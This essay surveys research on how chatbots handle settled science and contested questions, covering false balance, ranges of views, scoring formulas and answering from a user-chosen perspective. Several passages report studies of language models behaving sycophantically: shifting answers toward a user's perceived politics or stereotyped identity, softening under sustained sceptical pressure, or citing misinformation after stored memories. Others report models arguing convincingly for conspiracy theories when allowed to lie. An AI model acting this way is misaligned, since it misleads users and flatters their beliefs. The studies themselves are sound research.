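News organisations such as the BBC have tried to solve the problem with weight-of-evidence statements, which tell the reader how strongly the evidence or expert opinion supports each view. Journalists can still quote a dissenter if they add that most experts disagree. Koehler's participants had this information in its most precise form, but the comments still affected them. He calls weight-of-evidence reporting "an imperfect remedy" in *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*.

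Imundo and Rapp (2021), in *When fairness is flawed*, had more encouraging results from three experiments on climate change. People who read contrarian views thought experts agreed less, even when the consensus view appeared alongside, and the contrarian's level of expertise made no difference. But participants who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs and perceptions moved closer to the scientific position. Rapp attributes the harm partly to people's tendency to treat easily recalled claims as likely to be true, which means a myth can gain credibility just because a news report repeated it.

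These findings are compatible. Koehler measured how much two opposing comments weaken the effect of an expert count, while Imundo and Rapp measured how much a weight-of-evidence statement helps people who have already read contrarian arguments. Such a statement can help a lot even if the arguments still do some harm. A model can avoid most of the harm by including one and not giving the rejected view its own section.

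The model's wording of the statement may matter too. Rode and colleagues (2021) call the evidence for consensus messages mixed, and note that most studies have tested a single phrase about 97 per cent of climate scientists. The audience also matters. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) found in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* that falsely balanced coverage lowered perceived consensus on climate change overall, and lowered it more among supporters of free markets.

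Adding experts to one side of a debate may not help much. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 students at German universities a mock television debate about a vaccine for an invented disease. Some students saw three supporters of vaccination face three opponents, and others saw five supporters face one. The debate damaged attitudes to the vaccine, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that outnumbering the opponents reduced the damage. Having a supporter answer the opponent's claims did help.

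A short warning about false balance before the debate also slightly protected the students' willingness to be vaccinated. In the last of the three experiments, the warning had no significant effect on general attitudes to the vaccine. The results on rebuttal are probably more useful for a chatbot. If it tells a worried parent that five medical bodies recommend a vaccine, it should also explain what is wrong with the claim she heard, because the recommendations alone don't address her worry.

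### Do models retreat when the user is sceptical?

Developers have reason to expect false balance from language models, because models often shade their answers towards what a user seems to believe, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested whether sycophancy makes models retreat from settled science. The study asked three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some prompts asked about an established fact, and others asserted a common myth that the model should correct. Cheon kept the question the same but varied the user's attitude, which was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

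The paper reports 135,000 responses to single prompts, but its breakdown of three models, three subjects and 22,500 conditions multiplies to 202,500. Cheon scored the responses for false balance from 0 to 3 and counted phrases that asserted the consensus, hedged or presented two equal sides.

None of the three models gave falsely balanced answers in these single exchanges. On climate change, Llama's rate of consensus-asserting language nearly tripled, from 0.066 with neutral users to 0.185 with strongly sceptical ones. Qwen's rate rose by 0.054 and its tone softened somewhat, while Mistral's rate hardly changed. Expressing concern about the climate had almost no effect on any model's answers, so the change seems to be a response to scepticism in particular.

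The models were less steady when the user kept up the pressure for five turns, which a developer testing only single prompts would have missed. Llama's overall assertiveness on climate change fell only slightly, from 2.63 to 2.54, but it became less assertive by 0.38 when stating established facts and more assertive by 0.50 when correcting myths. Qwen's overall assertiveness fell by 0.22. Mistral's rose by 0.17, although scepticism had not affected it in single prompts.

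The results also varied by topic. When a sceptical user repeated a myth, Llama's consensus-asserting language rose by 0.133 for climate but fell by 0.050 for vaccines. The drop is small, but a parent who doubts vaccines needs a clear correction more than most users do. Qwen was much more consistent across the two topics, so not all models have this problem.

Cheon also tested whether the models represented the user's scepticism internally. He trained simple classifiers to tell neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones using only a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They reached 100 per cent accuracy for Llama and Qwen but at most 72 per cent for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral seemed robust only because it barely represented the user's scepticism. This fits Mistral's later change under sustained pressure, but 72 per cent is still better than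 chance, so its activations did contain some information about the scepticism. Cheon also tried to show that the internal signal caused Llama's behaviour, but the results were inconclusive.

This single-author study tested three models far smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and Cheon leaves open whether its findings apply to larger systems. The five-turn tests used a modest number of questions. Phrase counts are also a crude measure of quality, since a model can write "scientists agree" three times without giving a reason. As a check, Cheon had a judge compare pairs of Llama's responses, and the judge found the response to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6 per cent of pairs. This supports the general trend but leaves many exceptions, and a more assertive answer is not necessarily more convincing.

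There is little evidence on false balance in current chatbots, and most of it concerns related problems. Cheon says that nobody had measured false balance systematically across several models. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* reports that chatbots' accuracy varies with the topic, with whether a claim is true, false or borderline, and with the source given for it. Some of their explanations are partly correct but still misleading, which makes them hard to mark as right or wrong. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* notes that earlier evaluations typically covered one system and often used questions written by doctors. Members of the public may phrase questions differently and include doubts that could prompt a falsely balanced answer.

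*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) audited more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to see how stored memories about the user changed their behaviour. When the memory said that the user distrusted the media, the models cited misinformation more often overall, and the increase was concentrated in Anthropic's Claude models, especially Opus. Citing misinformation is different from presenting a settled question as open, but the result suggests that developers should also test with stored memories, since a user's doubts can affect an answer even if she never mentions them in the prompt.

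### What if the consensus is wrong?

Experts have been confidently wrong before. In 1980 most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then found that a bacterium caused most of these ulcers. A chatbot in 1980 would have given a wrong single answer, and critics of single answers can reasonably ask which of today's answers will look as wrong in forty years.

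A range of views would not have helped ulcer patients much in 1980. Hardly anyone was proposing bacteria as the cause, so the list would have contained acid, stress and perhaps spicy food. By 1985 Marshall and Warren had published their evidence, and a good answer could have said that most doctors still blamed acid, but that two Australian researchers had found a bacterium in most of the ulcer patients they examined and others were testing the finding. That answer would include the dissenting view because there was evidence for it. The hypothesis that the Sun is to blame for global warming could also be tested, but the cooling of the stratosphere counts against it. "Settled" describes the evidence so far, so developers should update a model's answers when the evidence changes.

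A single answer can also state its uncertainty. If a user asks how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, the model can give a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. These are the 2021 figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The range reflects uncertainty about the amount of warming, not about whether carbon dioxide warms the planet.

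A model can also make a correct answer less credible by overstating it. Vaccines don't cause autism, but they do cause a serious allergic reaction in roughly one dose in a million. A chatbot that calls vaccines completely safe is wrong, and a sceptical parent who discovers the error may also stop believing that vaccines don't cause autism.

The objection is strongest when a developer wrongly classifies a question as settled, because people can find a wrong answer as persuasive as a right one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had leading models argue for or against conspiracy theories, with prompts that allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants also trusted AI more after a model argued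 for a conspiracy than after one argued against it. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, but a user with no reason to doubt the answer may never ask for a correction.

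## When should the model set out a range of views, and what does a single verdict do instead?

A model should set out a range of views when informed people can reasonably disagree about the answer. Two doctors could accept the same statistics on assisted dying and still disagree about whether it should be legal, because one cares most about a dying patient's right to choose and the other about frail patients who might feel pressure to agree. A model that replies only "Yes, it should be legal" gives an overconfident verdict and chooses between those values for everyone who asks.

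The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people should engage with opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form", since someone who knows only his own side can't tell how good his reasons are. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites Mill in support of AI answers that present more than one side.

### What a good range contains

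Suppose a user asks, "Should assisted dying be legal?" A good answer might be:

> Supporters of assisted dying usually argue that people who are close to death should be able to decide how much suffering to bear. Some would also allow it for people with incurable conditions that aren't fatal, as the Netherlands does, because they may suffer for decades. Some opponents believe that deliberately ending an innocent life is always wrong, even at the person's request. Others mainly doubt that any safeguard can protect patients who feel they are a burden to their families. Oregon has allowed assisted dying for terminally ill adults since 1997. Most of the people who have used the law had cancer, and they mentioned losing their independence more often than pain. Better pain relief would help some patients, but it probably wouldn't end the debate. Much of the disagreement is about whether a person's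 own wish can justify helping them to die and, if it can, how much risk to vulnerable patients is acceptable so that others have the choice.

The first paragraph describes each view in terms that the people who hold it would accept. A model could easily describe the same four views unfairly, for instance by writing that opponents want to impose their religion on the dying, or that supporters think disabled people's lives are worth less. That answer would still cover both sides, but few people on either side would accept its description of their views.

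The second paragraph gives facts that both sides can accept. A user who assumed the debate was mainly about pain might have thought better hospices would settle it. The model should state these facts as definitely as it would answer any settled question. If campaigners for one side rely on a false statistic, the model can present their view without it, or say that the statistic is wrong.

The last paragraph shows where the views differ. Without it, the user would have four opinions and little idea how to choose between them. If she answers no to the first question, she doesn't need to think about safeguards. If she answers yes, she can look at how well safeguards have worked in places like Oregon, which is partly a factual matter.

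### Coverage and validity

The 2024 definition of Overton pluralism is all or nothing, but Wu and Bodhwani describe two scores that allow for partial success. Let O_H be the set of views on a question that people support or regard as defensible, and let O_M be the set of views in the model's reply. Then

Coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

Validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

Coverage is the share of the supported views that the reply includes. Validity is the share of the reply's views that people actually support.

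Suppose O_H contains the four views in the sample answer: legal for the terminally ill (A), legal for other incurable conditions too (B), illegal because killing is wrong (C), and illegal because safeguards fail (D). The table shows the scores for four possible replies.

| Reply | Views included | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Short list | A, C and one view that nobody holds | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
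| Padded list | A, C, D and three views that nobody holds | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Sample answer | A, B, C, D | 4/4 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |

Developers need to score both validity and coverage. If they scored only validity, the verdict would look as good as the sample answer. Scoring only coverage would rank the padded list above the short one, although half of the padded list's views have no supporters.

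They also need to remove duplicates. If a judge mistook a paraphrase of A for another supported view, the short list would seem to have three matches among four views, and both of its scores would rise to 0.75. Language models are prone to this mistake. When Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) asked models in *PERSPECTRA* to count the distinct opinions in passages built from online debates, the models tended to count too many. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking automated judges against people, particularly on views the judge may not know well.

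Padding can also appear during training. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic rewarded small models for covering the views in a reference set. When they rewarded coverage without rewarding distinct views, the replies kept getting longer, because a longer reply had more chances to match a reference view. A small extra reward for distinct views stopped replies from growing. On questions with five reference views, it raised the share of distinct views from 91.4 to 97.7 per cent without reducing coverage.

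Neither score can correct for a badly chosen O_H. If researchers surveyed only people who had never heard of the Dutch law, B might be missing from O_H, and a reply that included B would then score lower on validity only because the people surveyed didn't know about the law.

### How much space should each view get?

Even a reply with perfect scores can be unfair if it gives one view three paragraphs and another a sentence. Giving each view equal space can correct this, but the balance between sides then depends on how the model divides up the views. The sample answer has two views on each side. If it split D into worries about disabled people and worries about greedy relatives, opponents would get three-fifths of the space even though no one's opinion had changed. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point about systems that give equal weight to several components.

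Giving views space in proportion to public support would avoid this problem but cause others. If 80 per cent of a country supported a law, the law's opponents would get a fifth of the reply however good their arguments were. They may need more room, because readers are less likely to have heard their case. The model could instead use one sentence to report how popular each view is in polls, without cutting any argument short.

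Where the views make factual claims, the evidence should affect how much space each one gets. If the research clearly favours one side's prediction about a policy, the model should say so and needn't discuss the other prediction at the same length. But no study can show how much of the reply should go to autonomy and how much to the protection of life. Equal treatment is also less risky here than on settled questions, since Koehler's paired comments did little to change how people saw a divided panel of economists.

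Stray and colleagues propose measuring balance by readers' approval instead of length. Given two groups that disagree, they first reject any reply if another would please one group more without pleasing the other less. From the remaining replies, called the Pareto frontier, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the groups. Suppose the two groups' approval scores are 0.9 and 0.4 for one reply, 0.70 and 0.68 for another, and 0.5 and 0.5 for a third. The method rejects the third, despite its equal scores, because both groups prefer the second. It then chooses the second over the first because the gap is 0.02 rather than 0.5.

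Developers who prefer proportional balance could adapt this method to give more weight to the larger group. The method's main weakness is that people may disapprove of a reply because it contains a fact they dislike. Stray and colleagues limit this problem by using the method only for questions driven by values, such as whether to tax carbon, and not for whether the climate is changing. For most replies, a simpler rule is probably enough: the model should give each view room for its best argument and say in words how popular the view is and what evidence supports it.

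### How well do models cover the range?

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested eight models on OvertonBench, a benchmark with 60 questions and a US-representative sample of 1,208 people. For each question, the benchmark groups people with similar opinions and scores from 1 to 5 how well a model's reply represents each person's view. A group counts as covered if its average score is at least 4. The OvertonScore is the share of groups covered, averaged over the questions, so a perfect model would score 1.

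The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average. DeepSeek V3 scored highest but still failed to represent about three-fifths of the groups well. The order of the models may not mean much, because the scores are close together and an earlier pilot with 100 people and 30 questions ranked OpenAI's o4-mini first. Since large surveys are slow and expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also built an automated version that uses a language model as the judge. Its rank correlation with human judgements was 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order.

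Fu, Son and Bogunovic used this automated version and noticed that the judge's prompt often favours a reply that takes one stance, because the judge has to assess whether a particular person would feel that the *whole* reply represents her view. If a question has three opinion groups, a verdict that agrees with the first might score 4.6 with that group, 2.5 with the second and 1.5 with the third. It covers one group, so its OvertonScore is 0.33. A fair overview might score 3.7 with all three. It represents two of the groups much better than the verdict does, but its OvertonScore is zero because its score doesn't reach 4 with any group.

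They rewrote the prompt to ask whether the reply contains at least one clear view that matches the person's own. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 when they explicitly asked it for several perspectives. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.337 when asked the same way and 0.428 after they trained it to give ranges of views. They present these results as a separate measure. They had an interest in the change, since their own models produce multi-view replies, but their criticism seems right. A range of views is only meant to include the person's own view, which is different from making them feel that the reply speaks for them.

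A model can't cover the range of views just by taking the middle position. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) notes that OvertonScores had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. Someone who wants to ban assisted dying and someone who wants to allow it widely may both feel ignored by a model that recommends allowing it in a few cases. The scoring might also contribute, if people more readily give a 4 or 5 to a reply that takes their side.

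### How verdicts influence users

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, researchers had evidence that one-sided AI answers affect people's opinions. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes argued against it. They showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers, then asked them to judge a similar dilemma. People tended to follow the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most of them also thought they would have made the same judgement without it.

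Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected what these participants wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards, although they had not asked the model for its view.

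Later studies had similar results, although they extend these experiments to political attitudes rather than strictly replicating them. Stray and colleagues cite three from 2025 and 2026 (Lin et al., Bai et al. and Mernyk et al.) in which interacting with a language model changed people's attitudes. In a fourth (Potter et al.), attitudes changed even though nobody intended the model to persuade.

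Neither 2023 experiment tested a reply that set out several views, so they don't show how much less a range would influence people. Influence isn't always bad, since a good argument should change some minds. ChatGPT's advice on the dilemmas was a problem because a user could get either answer, regardless of the merits of the case.

### Different models, sources and languages

Newer models may be more consistent from one conversation to the next, but they can still disagree with each other. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) took 107 American controversies, including gun control, school uniforms and fighting in hockey, from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. They made models choose one of two positions on each, asking 90 times per issue with six neutral wordings. Five models answered on all 107 issues, and four more answered on ten issues that had divided the first five.

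In 38.6 per cent of the combinations of model and issue, the model chose the same side at least 95 per cent of the time. On 12 issues, two models differed by more than 80 percentage points in how often they chose a given side. Claude Opus 4 was strongly against school uniforms, unlike all the others, so the verdict a parent got on uniforms would have depended on which company's product she used. The forced choice exaggerates the problem, since some of these models might have given a range if allowed, but it does show which way they lean.

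Agreement between models wouldn't make a verdict reliable. In every trial, all the models took the position that AI benefits society, but it would be odd to treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

The models' positions also changed easily when the prompt included arguments, as it would after a chatbot searched the web. Given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. When a single argument in favour was added, it opposed the law 6.7 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4 often refused to take sides when the prompt contained no arguments, including in 83.3 per cent of its answers on gun control. The refusals disappeared once arguments were included, even balanced ones. All nine models are now more than a year old, so their exact positions may have changed, but search has made it more common for models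 to read someone's arguments before answering.

The language of the question can matter too. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models in 12 languages about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries, and analysed 75,896 answers. People disagree about who invented the radio, partly because "invented" could mean the first demonstration, the first patent or the first practical service. Russians tend to credit Alexander Popov, while Italians tend to credit Guglielmo Marconi.

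Only 4.6 per cent of answers in this study presented one inventor as settled fact. Another 60.5 per cent treated the question as fully open, and the rest named a main inventor but acknowledged rivals or a dispute. However, the inventors mentioned varied with the language of the question. Popov appeared in 85 per cent of answers to Russian questions but in only about half of the answers in other languages, while Marconi appeared in nearly every answer in every language. The models mentioned Bi Sheng, who made movable type in China centuries before Gutenberg, 19 percentage points more often in Chinese.

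Longer answers don't explain the extra names, since answers in an inventor's associated language were slightly shorter on average. After allowing for length, fame and other factors, asking in that language raised the odds of a mention by about 80 per cent. A mention isn't an endorsement, and a model may reasonably say more about a figure its readers know. Still, a user who asks in English and never sees Popov's name can't tell that the range is incomplete. Developers could test for such gaps by measuring coverage separately in each language against the same reference set.

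### Personal dilemmas

When a user asks about her own life, the model can often narrow the range of views. A country has to choose one policy on care for old people, and it will apply to families with very different circumstances and values. But a user who asks "Should I move my father into a care home?" is asking about one family, so she doesn't need a general discussion of filial duty and the welfare state.

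The model can instead ask what her father wants, whether he can still make his own decisions, and who is with him at night. If he has fallen twice and nobody can stay over, leaving things as they are is no longer sensible. If he understands the risk and refuses to leave, moving him against his will probably isn't sensible either. That might leave a paid night carer or a trial stay in a home near his friends. The user's values can narrow the choice further, because she and her father will have to live with it. One or two options may then remain.

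Models can also narrow the range too far. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, wrote 24 prompts about ambiguous social situations, such as a supervisor who has turned cold for no obvious reason. People disagree about these cases because they lack evidence, not because their values differ. The supervisor may be angry, ill or worried about her own job, and a model that has read three sentences can't know which. The researchers gave each prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash.

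Only nine of the model's 72 responses kept the uncertainty. The other 63 used cautious words such as "maybe" or "it seems" but still built the answer around one interpretation. For example, when a student worried that a teacher didn't think much of him, Claude hedged by saying he was "probably reading too much into it" but offered only its own explanation of the teacher's behaviour.

Sycophancy explains only part of this. The models developed the narrator's own interpretation in 36 per cent of first-person prompts and 19 per cent of third-person ones. In other cases they replaced it with a different but equally definite interpretation, more often when the prompt was in the third person.

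The study is small, and its responses date from March 2025. One researcher coded them and discussed the coding with the team, but they didn't report how often independent coders would agree. The researchers also set a strict standard for keeping uncertainty, failing any response whose advice assumed a particular interpretation. In one case a friend hadn't repaid a debt, and Gemini suggested "a direct, but gentle, conversation". The researchers counted this as settling the matter, because it treated the situation as awkwardness that the two friends could put right. But talking to the friend is also the best way to find out what happened. Good advice in an ambiguous situation is often a step that makes sense under several interpretations, and a model can recommend one without guessing which interpretation is true.

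### Are ranges evasive?

Some ranges of views let the model avoid the question, which is a common objection to giving them. "This is a complex issue with many perspectives" names no perspective and doesn't help the user, and refusing to discuss gun control is no better. But the sample answer on assisted dying takes a clear position on the facts and tells the user which questions she has to decide, even though it gives no verdict.

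Warnick and Smith's soft-directive approach would go further by having the model say which view it finds most reasonable and invite the user to disagree. This may work well in a classroom, because pupils have many teachers with different opinions and can get to know a teacher well enough to allow for her biases. But a popular chatbot gives the same opinion to millions of people, who may not notice how much it affects them. The opinion may also depend on what the model happened to read before it answered. Developers have set different rules about when a model may share political opinions.

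Another objection is that users prefer assertive answers and will leave a model that doesn't take their side. Stray and colleagues tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 political issues. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one AI reply on each, without knowing which model had written it. Some replies argued for one side, while balanced replies gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

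Users seem to prefer replies that agree with them, but not by much. On average, participants' approval was less than 10 per cent lower for the balanced replies than for replies that took their own side. The two sides' approval of the balanced replies differed by less than 5 per cent on average. Participants' reported trust in the model and willingness to use it again closely followed their approval ratings.

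Participants rated answers to other people's questions, which the researchers had adapted from Reddit posts. Someone who has just asked an angry question of their own may be less patient with the other side. Approval was lower when the question was politically or emotionally charged. The experiment also couldn't show which model people would choose after months of use.

Even a small preference for agreement among users could teach a model trained on their ratings to side with whoever is asking. There is already some sign of this. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' open-ended answers with the views in real online discussions, and found that the models covered fewer of those views once users had revealed their own beliefs. Developers also can't assume that a model's default replies are balanced. In the study by Stray and colleagues,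 the default replies of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all got more approval from the liberal side on average, while Grok's did not.

A user who reads the range and still wants one answer can tell the model which values matter most to her. The model can then work out what follows from them without having to decide for her that they are right.

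## When should the model answer from a perspective the user has chosen?

A model should answer from a single perspective when the user has asked for one. Suppose a student writes, "I've drawn the side against assisted dying in Thursday's debate. Help me write my opening speech." She needs a good argument for her side. Although the question is contested, a range of views would be little use to her because she isn't trying to make up her mind.

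### What the request fixes

A request like this fixes the conclusion, the values or the voice of the answer. It usually leaves the facts alone.

In a persuasive speech or essay, the model can choose the strongest arguments and leave out the other side's, because the audience expects advocacy, but it shouldn't invent evidence. If a student arguing against assisted dying wants to say that Oregon offers it to people who aren't terminally ill, the model should correct her. It can then suggest a point that the evidence supports, such as how many patients there mention a fear of being a burden.

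The student might also ask the model to play her opponent. The model can then argue hard and concede nothing, but a made-up statistic would waste her time, since she is preparing for a real opponent. If she asks the model whether a figure is true, she is no longer asking it to play a role and needs an honest answer.

In fiction, the user's request determines what a character believes and how he talks. A priest in a novel can condemn assisted dying without the model adding a paragraph for the other side. He can also get facts wrong, which would not be acceptable from an adviser.

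Advice within a tradition needs more care. Suppose a woman with type 1 diabetes writes, "I want to follow Islamic teaching. Do I have to fast during Ramadan?" She has chosen the source of her obligations, so the model needn't discuss whether religious fasting is worthwhile. But it should still tell her that going without food all day while taking insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. She needs this fact to apply the religious rule, because the Quran excuses people who are ill from fasting. If scholars disagree about what she owes for the days she misses, the model should tell her that too.

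An organisation's policy works in a similar way. If a housing charity gives priority to families with children, a caseworker who asks which applicant should get a flat is asking the model to apply that policy, not to judge whether it's fair. The model still needs other sources for how many children an applicant has and what housing law requires. If two families qualify equally and the policy has no tie-break, the model should say so instead of inventing one.

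A model may become less factually accurate when it takes on a perspective. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which giving models a persona reduced their factual accuracy. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) summarises work by Dash and colleagues, who found that models with political personas judged evidence by how well it fitted their assigned identity. A developer can check for this by asking the same factual questions with and without the persona.

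### Speaking in a voice, reporting a view and endorsing it

A model can use a perspective in three ways. Suppose a user asks whether you may lie to a murderer who wants to know where your friend is hiding. The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that you may not.

- **Speaking in his voice:** "I must not lie, even to this man."
- **Reporting his view:** "Kant argued that lying would be wrong even here."
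- **Endorsing it:** "You shouldn't lie, even here."

When a model speaks in a voice the user has requested, it makes no claim of its own about lying. When it reports Kant's view, it makes a claim about Kant, which may be wrong. "Kant thought that you may not lie" is more accurate than "A Kantian would say that you may not lie", because many later Kantians have tried to show that his theory permits some lies. If the model endorses Kant's view, it takes a side on a contested question, which a user who only wanted to know what Kant thought hasn't asked it to do.

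The choice of verb can turn a report of a view into an endorsement of it. "Kant recognised that lying is always wrong" implies that he was right, but replacing "recognised" with "argued" removes that implication.

When a user wants advice, reporting a perspective is usually safer than speaking from it. A Catholic user who asks what the Church teaches about IVF may later ask, "So what should I do?" If the model begins its reply with "According to Church teaching", she can see that it is still answering within the tradition. Readers of a short story don't need such reminders, and constant ones would ruin the story.

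### One question asked three ways

The table shows how a small change in a prompt can change the form of a good answer.

| Prompt | What the user wants | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Should the United States have stricter gun laws?" | Help with a contested question | The main views and the relevant evidence |
| "Give me the conservative case against stricter gun laws." | One side's argument | That argument, made well and with accurate facts |
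| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view. Should the United States have stricter gun laws?" | The model's view | The same views and evidence as with no perspective |

A user who mentions that she belongs to a conservative party hasn't asked for a conservative answer. She probably knows the conservative case already and may want to test it.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested almost the same wording on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most and checked which party's answers the models' answers were closer to. With no cue about the user, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. This fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the user was "a conservative Republican" and rose to between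 85 and 93 per cent when the user was a progressive Democrat.

The progressive cue may have made less difference because the models already assumed a left-leaning user. Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. The models picked the answer that Democrats favour 75 per cent of the time with no cue, and 87 per cent with the progressive cue. When asked to describe the person, they nearly always suggested a researcher, pollster or academic. The researchers acknowledge that models' accounts of themselves aren't reliable evidence of how they work. The cue may also have had less effect because a score that starts at 77 per cent has more room to fall than to rise. Still, developers shouldn't treat the answer to a prompt with no cue as the model's true opinion.

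These were multiple-choice questions, so the models couldn't set out a range of views as they can in ordinary conversation. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six deployed systems in 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked a question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT moved towards whichever side the user was on, while Grok did so only for conservatives. Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost never with anyone else, but it didn't move towards their view.

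All six systems went along with the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy rather than a lack of ability. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave every user the same position. Timoneda counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal, so a fair account of the abortion debate would count as one. The results therefore don't show whether Gemma's users got a useful answer.

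### When does adapting to the user become sycophancy?

Models should sometimes adapt without being asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of a model that stops recommending recipes with animal products once it learns that the user is vegan. Her diet determines which recipes she can use, but a user's political party has no bearing on which arguments about gun laws are sound.

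*Framing the Narrative* (2026) notes that some researchers describe adapting answers to a user's perspective as sycophancy and others as steerability. For the user, the important difference is whether she chose the perspective or the model guessed it. If she chose it, she knows the answer is one-sided and can ask for the other side. If the model guessed it, the one-sided answer looks like a general one, and she may take it as independent support for what she already believed.

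The cues to a user's perspective can be subtle. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT's answers varied with statements about the user's views, although those statements named no party or country.

The model's guess about the user's views can also be wrong. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models a description of the user's political group, an opinion from the user, or both. Other models scored the answers from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The description alone moved every model's answers towards the position the model associated with that group. When a user from a group called "Committed Conservatives" expressed a left-leaning opinion, answers from Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved nearly seven points to the right, towards the stereotype. The scoring models agreed less when the description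 and opinion conflicted, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

Users may find this kind of sycophancy hard to notice. The judges found that 9 per cent of answers left out one side's facts or arguments when the model knew nothing about the user. The share rose to 28 per cent when the user gave an opinion, but only to 20 per cent when the model had just the group description. Many of the answers that shifted must still have looked balanced.

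Giving the model a persona of its own didn't stop a user's cues from shifting its answers. In tests on five of the models, the persona affected the positions the model took, but it explained at most 1.3 per cent of the variation in how far the cues moved them. When cues suggest that a user wants a conservative answer, the model would do better to set out the range of views and offer to develop the one she chooses.

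### How to test whether a model is faithful to a perspective

A model that changes its answers when given a perspective may still represent that perspective badly. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring how close the model is to real people's answers before and after it gets the perspective. For a group g,

Δ_g = D(P₀, P_H^g) − D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)

where P_H^g is the group's own distribution of answers, P₀ is the model's with no perspective, and P_{s=g} is the model's when asked for the group's perspective. D is a measure of the distance between two distributions. A positive Δ_g means that the perspective brought the model closer to the group.

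In a hypothetical survey on the earlier question about car-free streets, 20 per cent of residents with limited mobility favour broad expansion (A), 60 per cent exemptions (B) and 20 per cent current access (C). When given no perspective, a hypothetical model chooses these answers 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. Total variation, a common measure of distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. The model starts at a distance of (0.3 + 0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.30 from the residents.

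The table shows three ways the model might answer when asked to speak as one of these residents.

| Answers A, B, C (%) | Change from no perspective | Distance from residents | Δ_g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 55, 20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | +0.25 |
| 0, 100, 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 10, 10, 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

A model that always answers B has moved in the right direction but too far, because it treats a majority view as unanimous. A model that mostly answers C may reflect an assumption that disabled people depend on cars. Both models' answers changed more than twice as much as the accurate model's but ended up further from the residents' answers than they were at the start, so a developer who measured only the change would rank the accurate model last.

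Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad perspectives can lead to stereotyping of this kind. To detect it, Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which the group hardly differs from other people. If disabled residents want potholes fixed as much as their neighbours do, a different answer from the model for disabled residents would suggest stereotyping. The improvement should also remain when the perspective is reworded, and the model's unrelated abilities shouldn't get worse.

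A positive Δ_g doesn't show that the model represents the group accurately. If its distance from the residents fell from 0.30 to 0.28, it would have improved but would still represent them poorly. Matching the group's full distribution is a stricter requirement.

The formula also needs a group that researchers can survey. If the user chooses a value, such as "Put access for disabled people first", a judge would have to check the answer's reasoning instead. The evidence for Kant's perspective is in his books, and the evidence for an organisation's perspective may be in its written rules or past decisions.

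### Following an organisation's policy

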